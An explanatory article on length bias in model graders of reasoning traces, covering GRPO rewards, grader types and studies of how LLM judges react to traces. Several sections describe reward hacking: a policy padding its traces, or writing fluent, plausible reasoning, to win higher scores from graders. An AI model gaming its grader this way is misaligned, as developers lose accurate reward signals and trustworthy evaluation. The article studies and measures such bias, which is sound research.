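# Length bias in model graders of reasoning traces

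## What model graders do, and when a preference for length is a bias

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. The user sees the final answer, or a program compares it with a known solution. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can score arithmetic, but for proofs, essays and much else, developers use another model, called the grader.

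Researchers have long suspected that model graders give longer texts higher scores just because they are longer. This is hard to confirm or rule out for reasoning traces, partly because a trace's length correlates with the difficulty of the problem, the correctness of the answer and the details of the training method.

### How rewards change the model

The model in training goes by the name of policy. One widely used training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each step of that run the policy received 32 questions and wrote 16 outputs for each. A rule scored every output for a correct answer and for the required format. GRPO then turned each reward into an advantage, which compares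 an output with the other outputs on the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) more likely if its output has a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 outputs are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

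DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later model from the same company, describes a variant that subtracts the mean but leaves out the division.

### Where rules run out

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed rule, such as whether an answer matches a known one or passes a set of tests. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on a strong open model's mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were right.

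A rule can easily reject a correct answer that is written in a different form, such as 90° instead of 0.5π, or 180 minutes instead of 3 hours. On average the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers, and the share fell as the model that wrote the answers got stronger. On a set of general science questions, one checker accepted just 47%.

How much it matters whether a rule or a model does the grading depends on the form of the answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training on rewards from a rule with training on rewards from a model. The source of the rewards made little difference when the answers were mostly numbers, but a large difference when they were complex mathematical objects.

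Neither an essay nor a proof in ordinary prose has a final answer to match. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by written criteria, states that programs cannot check the vast majority of real-world tasks. Even when a rule can check the answer, a developer may also want the trace assessed, because invalid steps sometimes lead to a correct answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 accordingly uses rules and a length penalty to score reasoning and agent tasks, and a model with a separate list of criteria for each prompt to score general tasks.

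### The kinds of grader

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sorts graders by what they produce (a bare number or text) and by whether they score the whole output or each step. The categories overlap because a grader that produces text can also score each step.

| Grader | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | The question and an output | One number, with no explanation |
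| LLM judge (a general model with grading instructions) | The question, one or more outputs, often a list of criteria | A score or a choice between outputs |
| Generative reward model (a language model trained to grade) | Much the same as an LLM judge | A verdict in text, often after reasoning of its own |
| Reference-based verifier | The known answer and an output, usually with the question | Whether the output agrees with the known answer |
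| Process reward model | The question and the trace, in steps | A score for each step |

*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to search for sources and write long answers, uses a simple LLM judge. The judge reads the final response and one written criterion, and returns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

A generative reward model needs its own training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score sample responses on each criterion, and the median score becomes the grader's target. The grader is then rewarded for well-formed output and for verdicts that match the target, while its free-form reasoning is neither rewarded nor penalized.

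*General-Reasoner* (2025) describes a reference-based verifier, a small model that reasons in writing and then returns true or false for whether the policy's answer is equivalent to the known one.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets step-level information from an ordinary LLM judge. The judge reads a reference solution and the trace in numbered sentences, and returns the number of the first wrong sentence. Its instructions say never to flag a step for being unnecessary or verbose, but to count repetitive or incoherent text as a mistake.

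### Length bias as a causal effect

Take a small problem. A family buys three train tickets at 14 euros each and pays with a 50-euro note. How much change does it get? One trace has three lines:

> Three tickets cost 3 × 14 = 42 euros.
> The change is 50 − 42 = 8 euros.
> The answer is 8.

Another takes the same steps and restates them:

> Each ticket costs 14 euros and there are three of them, so they cost 3 × 14 = 42 euros.
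> In other words, the price of all three tickets together is 42 euros.
> The family pays with 50 euros, and the tickets cost 42 euros.
> The change is therefore 50 − 42 = 8 euros.
> That is, 42 of the 50 euros are gone and 8 are left.
> The answer is 8.

The extra text is padding, which lengthens the trace without adding valid reasoning. A fair grader gives both traces the same score. If a grader gives the short trace 0.90 and the padded one 0.92, its length bias on this pair is +0.02. If the padded trace scores lower, the bias is negative. In general, a grader's length bias is the score of the longer version of a trace minus the score of the shorter version, with content and correctness unchanged, averaged over many traces.

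The definition also covers wrong traces. If both versions contain the error 3 × 14 = 44 and carry it through to an answer of 6, they deserve the same low score. The definition does not cover a trace that is longer because it includes a useful step, such as the line "Check: 42 + 8 = 50". A grader that gives a higher score for the check may or may not be doing what the developer wants, but it isn't rewarding length alone.

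*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this definition for any attribute of a response. It uses the average treatment effect from causal inference, which here is the expected change in the score if one could change only that attribute. *RATE* applies this to chat-style reward models, and *CoLD* (2025) uses a similar idea to separate the effects of correctness and length on a process reward model's score.

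Such pairs don't occur naturally, so someone has to write the second version, and there are many ways to make a trace longer. Filler sentences might affect a grader's scores even if restated steps don't, so a result for one kind of padding may not hold for another. Trimming long traces can also give a different figure from padding short ones. And a model that does the rewriting tends to change other things too. In experiments by Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes it hadn't been asked to fix, and the reward model scored the cleaner text higher.

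### Three things that look like length bias

Length bias is most often confused with a correlation between length and score. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early paper on chat models, plotted the scores of 4,000 outputs against their lengths, found that longer outputs scored higher, and treated this as length bias. But a perfect grader would also score longer outputs higher if the better answers in the sample happened to be longer. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models, comparing the plain difference in average scores between longer and shorter answers with their causal estimate of the effect of length. The plain difference was much larger, and they suggest that the apparent bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages.

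With reasoning traces, the correlation can mislead in the opposite direction. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found on six mathematics benchmarks that longer outputs were more often wrong, probably in part because hard problems lead to both more text and more errors. Suppose that 70% of short traces and 40% of long ones are right. A grader that scores correctness perfectly will average 0.7 on the short traces and 0.4 on the long ones, and will seem to penalise length. If the grader also adds 0.1 to the score of every long trace, the averages become 0.7 and 0.5, and it will still seem to penalise length even though it is now biased in favour of it.

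Growth in trace length during training is weak evidence as well, because traces also grow without a model grader. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced steadily longer outputs under a purely rule-based reward. One sudden jump occurred because Guo and colleagues raised the cap on output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

Han and colleagues work out when a right-or-wrong reward should lengthen outputs. An output of 500 tokens contains 499 tokens that carry the text on and one that ends it. A positive advantage reinforces them all, and a negative one discourages them all. Add up the pushes to continue, subtract the pushes to stop, and use the fact that the advantages in a group sum to zero. What remains is the sum of each output's advantage times its length, which for a right-or-wrong reward comes to

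N × σ × (average length of correct outputs − average length of wrong outputs)

where N is the number of outputs in the group and σ the standard deviation of their rewards. So the reward lengthens outputs only when the correct ones are already the longer ones. The derivation assumes that every output ends before the cap and that every token counts equally in the update.

Many implementations weight tokens unequally. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO in its usual form divides each output's contribution by its length. A long wrong output therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one, so wrong outputs can grow longer even if the reward doesn't favor length.

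Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, think this effect is minor in GRPO and serious in GSPO, a related algorithm. They trained the same model twice with the same data and rewards, changing only the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates. Outputs got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. When they added a set of harder mathematics problems to the training data, outputs got longer under GSPO too. A developer who sees traces lengthen would therefore need to rule out the data and the loss function before blaming the grader.

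The last confusion is between the length of the trace and the length of the grader's own reasoning. Some graders return a verdict directly, and others write at length first. Either kind may score traces fairly or be badly biased by their length. When Huang and colleagues report that small verifiers can overthink straightforward cases, they mean the verifier's own reasoning, and they are concerned with the correct answers it misses, not with how it would score a padded trace.

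### Why a small bias matters in training

A bias of 0.02 might be harmless in a one-off comparison of two models, but it can matter in training because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group.

If the policy always gets a question right, a rule gives all sixteen outputs the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update. Suppose a model grades the same sixteen outputs instead, giving 0.90 to each of eight plain ones and 0.92 to each of eight padded ones. The mean is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the padded outputs get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this trivial difference in reward produces the same advantages as if half the outputs were right and half wrong. The DeepSeek-V3.2 version skips that division, so the advantages would be +0.01 and −0.01, which are much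 smaller but still favor the padded outputs.

Real scores are noisier than this. With a random scatter of 0.05 in the grader's scores, the average advantage of a padded output falls to about +0.2. Over thousands of updates, though, the scatter largely cancels out, leaving the bias. Each update also makes the policy's traces somewhat longer. The next group varies around that new length, and the longest traces again have an advantage for as long as the score keeps rising with length.

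Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as amplification. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at the task, and they treat verbosity as a typical target because surface features are easier for the policy to produce than better reasoning. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they feared such exploitation. For general tasks, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because they had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

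*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports training runs that may show this process. The policy's outputs shrank almost to nothing under a plain outcome reward. They grew without limit under rubric-based rewards with no length penalty, and stayed stable when the penalty was restored. These results are consistent with a length bias in the grader but don't establish one, because longer answers may actually satisfy more rubric items.

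## How grading reasoning differs from grading chat replies

Research on length bias began with chat models. The usual grader there is a reward model trained on pairs of replies, each pair labeled with the reply a person preferred. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used such graders to train a small model on three kinds of task: general questions that need long answers, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversation. Replies got longer on all three, and the average on the general questions rose from 100 tokens to 230.

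The study measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting replies into bands of 20 tokens and comparing scores before and after training within each band. With length held roughly constant, only 2% of the gain remained on general questions, compared with 27% on conversation and 53% on technical questions, where replies were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

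They then replaced the learned grader with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 120 tokens, a reply of 120 tokens scores 1 and a reply of 60 or 180 tokens scores 0.5, regardless of content. A panel of language-model judges compared the model's replies from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Win rate with the learned grader | Win rate with the length formula |
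|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 63% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues point out that the judges may well have favored long replies. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the general questions, picking the longest of eight replies from the original model gave longer text than the formula did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for drifting from the original model kept the policy from using repetitive filler, so it had to reach the target length with more descriptive writing.

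The longer reply was preferred in only 56% to 63% of the labelled pairs, but the graders exaggerated this preference. Among eight replies to the same general question, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72. The graders learned very little from most pairs, and the few they learned with confidence were mostly pairs in which the longer reply had won.

### When a longer reply deserves to win

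A longer reply often contains more of what the user asked for. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats the quality of a reply as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and tone, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, measured as conditional entropy, and it grows with length.

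Hu and colleagues had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write replies to 805 instructions under various prompts, then had the same model judge them against its ordinary replies. Replies written to be concise won 16% of the time, and detailed ones won 66%. Human raters also preferred detail, with win rates of 11% and 62%. But when the researchers pasted the same reply three times in a row, its win rate dropped below 50%. Replies full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Of these experiments, the tripled reply comes closest to testing length with content held fixed, and this judge penalised the added length, though newer judges may not.

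GPT-4 could still favor length more than human raters did. When judging answers to a question about whether a tweet was offensive, it preferred one of more than 500 words to a much shorter one that the raters liked better. Hu and colleagues therefore built AdapAlpaca, which compares each reply with a reference reply from the same 200-word band. This brought the judge's win rates to within about one percentage point of the human ones, down from a gap of three to five points. With length matching, the measured gain from preference training for a 70-billion-parameter chat model also fell, from 8.3 points to 7.0. Most of the gain remained, though the judge had also written the references.

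Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, regard length bias as one of the most persistent problems in chat reward models. They say a grader has this bias when it prefers a longer reply whose content is no better than the shorter one's.

### What changes when the text is a reasoning trace

The standard of quality in chat is what raters prefer. If they prefer long replies, their labels will favor length, and a grader with the same bias will pass any test against those labels. A mathematics answer is right or wrong regardless of raters' preferences, so an auditor can collect wrong outputs, sort them by length, and check whether the grader accepts the long ones more often.

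Checking the final answer doesn't verify the reasoning in the trace. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 incorrect traces from tasks with an integer answer. In 434 of them, the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Some contained no arithmetic, some contradicted their final answer, and some chose a number before counting and then confirmed it. Traces with correct answers showed the same mismatch.

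Most traces also have no reader who wants the information. Some providers show users only a summarised paraphrase of a hidden trace. People who do read traces don't seem grateful for the detail: in the interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who were looking for errors described traces as too long, repetitive and badly structured, and several couldn't connect premises to conclusions. A definition or an analogy can earn its place in a chat reply by helping the user. In a trace it helps only if it makes the final answer more likely to be right. (A developer who wants people to audit traces has a reason to reward clarity, but that is hardly a reason to reward length.)

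Each extra step is also a chance to make an error. If every step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a 20-step trace is free of errors 82% of the time and a 100-step trace only 37%. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) suggests that accumulating errors are one reason longer traces often coincided with lower accuracy on proof problems.

Real models do correct themselves, but the text they abandon can still lower their accuracy. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took incorrect traces and cut each one off after an attempt that the model had abandoned. They then let the model continue, with the failed attempt either left in or removed. When the cut came after the last failed attempt, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 10% of the time with the attempt left in and 24% with it removed. Across two models, and for both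 first and last failed attempts, removal raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points.

Length can also hide errors, since one wrong line is probably easier to miss among two hundred than among three. Fluent reasoning can lead a grader to mark the answer as correct. Finally, a grader can score a trace step by step, which chat graders rarely do. If the developer adds up those scores, a trace can get a higher total just by having more steps.

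### Longer traces are more often wrong

The Decoder's February 2026 article *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that the longer answer was more often wrong in 72% of the cases that had both right and wrong answers. The article covers a ByteDance study, *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which cites the figure from a Microsoft Research paper, *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025). The article gives no source for the figure, so it reads like ByteDance's own result.

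The original finding is narrower than the article suggests. Shrivastava and colleagues used one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, to generate several answers to each question in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. In 72% of the questions with both right and wrong answers, the longer answers were more likely to be wrong. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the percentage is based on at most 30 questions. Microsoft had trained this model with a reward that penalised long correct answers, which may have contributed to the pattern.

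In ByteDance's measurement on 500 mathematics problems, Huang, Xia and colleagues marked the step at which the correct answer first appeared in each correct output. In more than half of these outputs, the model kept writing after that step. In one example, it had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. This is evidence of surplus text in correct traces, but it doesn't show whether long traces are wrong. Some of the surplus may look wasteful only in hindsight, since a model that has just found an answer can't look up whether it is correct.

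Still, the direction of the 72% figure is correct. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models. Wrong answers averaged over 5,500 tokens longer than right answers to the same problem. Feng and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics and science questions, with 16 traces per question. They subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness so that differences in question difficulty couldn't produce a correlation. For most models, shorter traces were more often right. The relation was clearest on hard mathematics questions and mixed on easy ones.

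Wrong traces are longer partly because a model that gets stuck may write until it hits the token limit, and its answer is then marked wrong. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, which used problems too hard for the models to solve reliably, the median correct trace had about 2,100 tokens and the median trace with a wrong integer about 2,700. Traces that returned no integer had a median of 6,400, and nearly all of them ended at the limit. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that wrong outputs tend to be longer even well below the limit, so truncation can't be the only cause.

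The relation between length and accuracy isn't a straight line either. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten answers per question from two small models on two mathematics datasets and ranked them by length. The most accurate rank was the shortest in one of the four combinations of model and dataset, the second shortest in two, and the fourth shortest in one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports that accuracy rises and then falls with length, for DeepSeek-R1 and two other families of models. In programming the relation can even reverse. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that on hard tasks more steps went with more success for some models, strongly for one of them, while others showed only a weak relation.

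Length may mostly be a stand-in for failed attempts. Feng and colleagues found that the share of a trace's steps in abandoned branches predicted correctness more consistently than length did. Choosing the trace with the lowest share from 64 candidates raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. Choosing the shortest trace also helped most models, but by less, and it didn't help one of them.

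### What long traces are good for

Still, short traces aren't good in themselves, because hard problems take more work. Shrivastava and colleagues found that answers grew from about 4,000 tokens on the easiest quarter of AIME questions to over 20,000 on the hardest. That increase could instead come from models failing on the hard questions. Failure can't explain the extra length in a comparison by Su and colleagues, which uses only questions that a model got right ten times out of ten. One of their models used 1,691 tokens on average when the other model also found the question easy, and 2,833 when the other model didn't.

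Strict limits on length can also lower accuracy. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces from one model on AIME problems. On the 2024 problems, discarding every output over 10,000 words raised accuracy from 73% to 83%, but discarding every output over 8,000 words lowered it from 73% to 72%.

In the same traces, backtracking alone was a poor sign of failure. More than 90% of the correct ones contained at least one moderate backtrack, where the model withdrew a conclusion or redid a derivation. On the 2024 problems, the first came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. Wrong traces differed in that the backtracking continued and came in clusters. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4% to 5% of lines were moderate backtracks if the answer was right, compared with 21% to 25% if it was wrong. The model that wrote the traces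 also labelled the backtracks, so the exact rates deserve some caution. Feng and colleagues found almost no relation between correctness and how early the first failed step came. The two findings may be compatible if the amount of failed work matters more than when it starts.

Checking an answer after finding it seems to improve accuracy only slightly. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight models wrote after first proposing an answer. Over 90% of these later passages only confirmed an existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer still raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but it used 17% to 48% of all tokens, a tradeoff some developers would accept. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checking after the answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's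 failures, all of them formatting errors.

Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models to imitate traces that stopped at either the first proposed answer or the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longer traces produced models that were about 4 points more accurate, almost entirely because their first answers were better. Repeated confirmation can therefore be useful training material even when it does little to improve the trace that contains it.

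### What the differences predict about a grader's mistakes

A grader trained on chat preferences has learned to reward detail. It will probably overrate reasoning traces filled with definitions and restatements, especially when it can't verify the answer and has little else to judge by. Giving it the known answer should reduce the problem. In chat, this bias wastes some of the reader's time, but in reasoning it can also reduce accuracy, because a grader that favours the longer answers to the same hard question will often favour wrong ones. Users who never see the trace won't complain about it, so the developer has to check for the bias.

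A grader trained on traces labelled right or wrong could easily become biased against length. The chat graders studied by Singhal and colleagues learned a strong preference for long replies from labels that favoured them only slightly. In mathematics, short traces are more often labelled correct, so the same shortcut would lead a grader to mark down long, correct solutions to hard problems. Its overall accuracy might look fine, since the shortcut usually works, but its errors would be concentrated in long correct traces and short wrong ones. If the labels come only from final answers, the grader will also learn to accept bad steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

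When a grader checks each step for errors, longer traces give it more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps and rejects any trace with a flag. If the false alarms are independent, it will reject 18% of correct 20-step traces and 63% of correct 100-step ones. A grader that reads the whole trace and gives it one score is more likely to miss a single bad line, especially in a long trace. Adding up step scores favors long traces even if each score is accurate.

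Graders could misjudge traces by reacting to the wording of self-correction, such as "wait" and "let me check". A grader that raises the score for these phrases will overrate traces that go back over the same steps late on and never settle on an answer, while one that lowers the score will penalize the early corrections found in most correct traces.

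## Deciding whether the grader sees the reasoning

A developer setting up a grader has to decide what to put in its prompt. In answer-only grading, the prompt contains the question and the final answer but not the trace. The developer can also include the trace as evidence and still ask only whether the answer is right, or ask for a grade on whether the trace's steps are sound.

In the train ticket example, a grader that sees only the answer, 8, has to work out the change itself. If it also sees the trace, it can check that 3 × 14 = 42 and 50 − 42 = 8, which is easier, but it could also accept the trace without checking it. If the policy instead writes 3 × 14 = 44 and then 50 − 44 = 8, the two errors cancel and the answer is still correct. That output should pass if the developer asked the grader to judge the answer, and fail if the developer asked it to judge the reasoning.

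Hiding the trace from the grader is the simplest protection against length bias, because the trace's length can't affect a grader that never sees it. But the grader also loses any useful information in the trace, and how much it loses varies a lot from one grader to another.

### How a trace changes a judge's verdicts

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, directly compared judgments made with and without the reasoning trace. DeepSeek-V3.1 and three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open Chinese models, each wrote a trace and a short answer to every question. Up to ten LLM judges then assessed each answer both ways. The study took 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual (Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts) and two mathematical (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder MATH-500).

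The judges didn't get the known answers. They were instructed to reply only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. A rejection could therefore mean either that the judge judged the answer wrong or that it couldn't determine whether it was correct. Unlike many graders used in training, the judges also couldn't reason in writing before giving a verdict.

The smallest Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, answered 116 of 500 Natural Questions correctly (23.2%). When judging these answers, the same model accepted 57.8% of them without the traces and 88.0% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate instead fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when it was shown the traces. Tu and colleagues give each kind of error as a percentage of all 500 answers, which makes the error rates look smaller than they are. The table converts their figures into counts.

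| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, of 384: without → with trace | Right answers accepted, of 116: without → with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 191 → 329 | 98 → 111 |
| Qwen3-14B | 192 → 311 | 98 → 109 |
| Qwen3-32B | 287 → 309 | 110 → 109 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 295 → 354 | 104 → 112 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 223 → 286 | 109 → 109 |
| GLM-4-32B | 236 → 320 | 112 → 115 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 74 → 219 | 87 → 99 |
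| GPT-4o | 117 → 110 | 103 → 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 173 → 90 | 106 → 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 110 → 29 | 105 → 65 |

Tu and colleagues class the last three judges as strong and the other seven as weak, based on their size and how well they answer questions themselves. All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the traces. The increase was largest for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was the most accurate of the ten judges without traces. Its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 52.8% when it saw them. So a judge's accuracy on bare answers is a poor guide to its accuracy with traces.

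In one example, a trace misled weak judges. Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl in a Green Day music video was, and it named the wrong woman. Its trace placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a consistent account of how this woman came to be in the video. In another example, the question was when Toyota first came to the United States. The trace concluded that it was 1958 but mentioned that some sources give 1957, the known answer, for the first import. Strong judges rejected the 1958 answer, and the uncertainty in the trace may have helped them.

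The improvement in the strong judges is less impressive than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the truth in 84.0% of cases when it saw the traces, up from 75.8% without them, but it also rejected 51 of the 116 right answers, up from 11. Agreement rose only because wrong answers were so common in this sample. If half the answers had been right and Claude had made each kind of error at the rates seen here, showing it the traces would have lowered its accuracy from about 81% to 74%. Such a judge would give a policy in training no reward for nearly half of its right answers.

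DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected more answers on HotpotQA when given the traces. It accepted 25 of the 367 wrong answers, down from 57 without the traces, but rejected 91 of the 133 right ones, up from 50. Its overall agreement dropped slightly, from 78.6% to 76.8%, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

### When most answers are right

When Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, saw the traces on GSM8K, it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without them. Its agreement with the truth still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. Qwen3-8B had answered 94% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94%. Tests on easy problems should therefore count accepted wrong answers separately, because overall accuracy can rise while the grader stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

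Tu and colleagues built a balanced set from MATH-500, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers. Qwen3-14B accepted 24 of the wrong answers without the reasoning traces and 61 with them. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 56%, little better than chance. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception and improved from 53% to 64%, mostly because it rejected fewer right answers. None of the three strong judges improved. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96% without the traces to 90% with them.

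Seeing the trace can help a judge a good deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to GSM8K, it accepted 274 of 478 right answers without the traces and 422 with them, while the number of wrong answers it accepted rose only from 3 to 6, out of 22. This makes sense for arithmetic, because a judge that must reply in one word has no room to do the calculation but can follow the one in the trace. If the judge could reason in writing first, it could do the calculation itself, and the trace would probably help less.

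The trace for a factual question is different because it consists mostly of things the policy recalls. A judge that hasn't learned the fact can only check whether the recollection sounds right.

### Better writers mislead better judges

Even the strong judges handled traces well only when a fairly weak model had written them. The next table shows the share of wrong answers to Natural Questions that two of these judges accepted, for each model that wrote the answers and traces.

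| Model that wrote the answer | GPT-4o as judge: without → with trace | DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge: without → with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% → 29% | 45% → 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% → 37% | 49% → 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% → 38% | 48% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% → 87% | 18% → 94% |

Both judges did their best grading on DeepSeek-V3.1's answers when they couldn't see its traces, but they accepted nearly all of its answers when they could. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less affected, but it still accepted 169 of 268 wrong answers with the traces, up from 31 without them, and its accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces look plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong.

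This is probably the most worrying result in the study for anyone planning to use a judge in training. The policy improves during training, but the judge usually stays the same. A judge that makes good use of traces at the start may accept almost any of them by the end, even if the policy never learns to deceive it. The test would have to use traces from a model at least as good as the policy is expected to become.

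A related experiment tested whether it matters which model does the judging. Three Qwen3 models answered questions and judged each answer immediately afterwards. Qwen3-8B rated 61.4% of its answers as certain. As a separate judge of its own output, it accepted 61.7% with the traces and 53.7% without them. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The largest model's results were less clear-cut, and it accepted slightly fewer of its answers when it judged itself. A fresh copy of the policy therefore gives little protection as a judge if it reads the trace.

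### A trace's presence and its length

These results don't prove length bias. Adding a trace makes an answer much longer, but it also adds facts, calculations, expressions of doubt and a confident ending, any of which might influence a judge. The comparison between writers doesn't prove length bias either, because Tu and colleagues didn't match the traces of different models for length.

One experiment did lengthen the traces, by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences at either the beginning or the end. The sentences were about the Earth's orbit, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in the human body, and the largest ocean and tallest mountain. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge accepted, on a sample of Natural Questions for which 44.8% of the answers were right.

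| Judge | No trace | Original trace | Four sentences at the start | Four sentences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The longer trace did worse in every case except Qwen3-32B with the irrelevant sentences at the end. These sentences are padding, so GPT-4o's length bias on this test is −30 percentage points when they come at the start and −9 when they come at the end. Both versions add the same amount of text, so length can't explain the gap. Tu and colleagues think fluency explains it, because the sentences interrupt the reasoning and judges take an interruption at the start as a sign that the whole trace is bad.

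DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of the answers when almost 45% were right, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones because of a few sentences of trivia. Making some of those sentences false lowered the acceptance rate further in most cases, but more false sentences didn't always lower it more. With the sentences at the start, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of answers when all four were true, 13.4% when one was false, 8.6% when two were, and 23.4% in the version meant to be entirely false.

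A policy would be more likely to pad its traces by restating steps or confirming a result again, as in the six-line version of the train-ticket trace, than by adding random trivia. The experiment doesn't cover this kind of padding, which leaves the reasoning fluent. If judges respond to fluency, their scores might well stay the same, or even rise, when a trace repeats itself smoothly.

### Grading the trace itself

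A developer who wants the reasoning graded has to show it to the grader. Of the three arrangements, this is the only one in which the policy should lose reward for a right answer with bad reasoning. It is also the most exposed to length bias, because each additional step is something else the grader can credit or penalize.

Tu and colleagues argue that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to grade the reasoning reliably, since that requires checking every intermediate claim and the logic that connects them. This seems right for factual questions but is less obvious in mathematics, where a grader may be able to confirm each line of a proof that it could never have found.

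Sound reasoning and right answers also occur together less often than one might expect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found that even some correct answers didn't follow from the visible reasoning. A grader that penalized every mismatch would withhold reward from many right answers, and the policy could respond by writing tidier justifications for answers it had reached in some other way. Tu and colleagues similarly argue that, in their own task, a judge asked whether an answer is correct makes an error if it rejects the answer because of a flawed trace.

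A developer should therefore ask for separate scores for the answer and the trace, which at least makes the errors visible. If the prompt asks whether the output is "good", one grader may punish the double slip in the ticket problem and another may let it pass, and the developer won't be able to tell a biased grader from one that understood the question differently.

### Answer-only grading in practice

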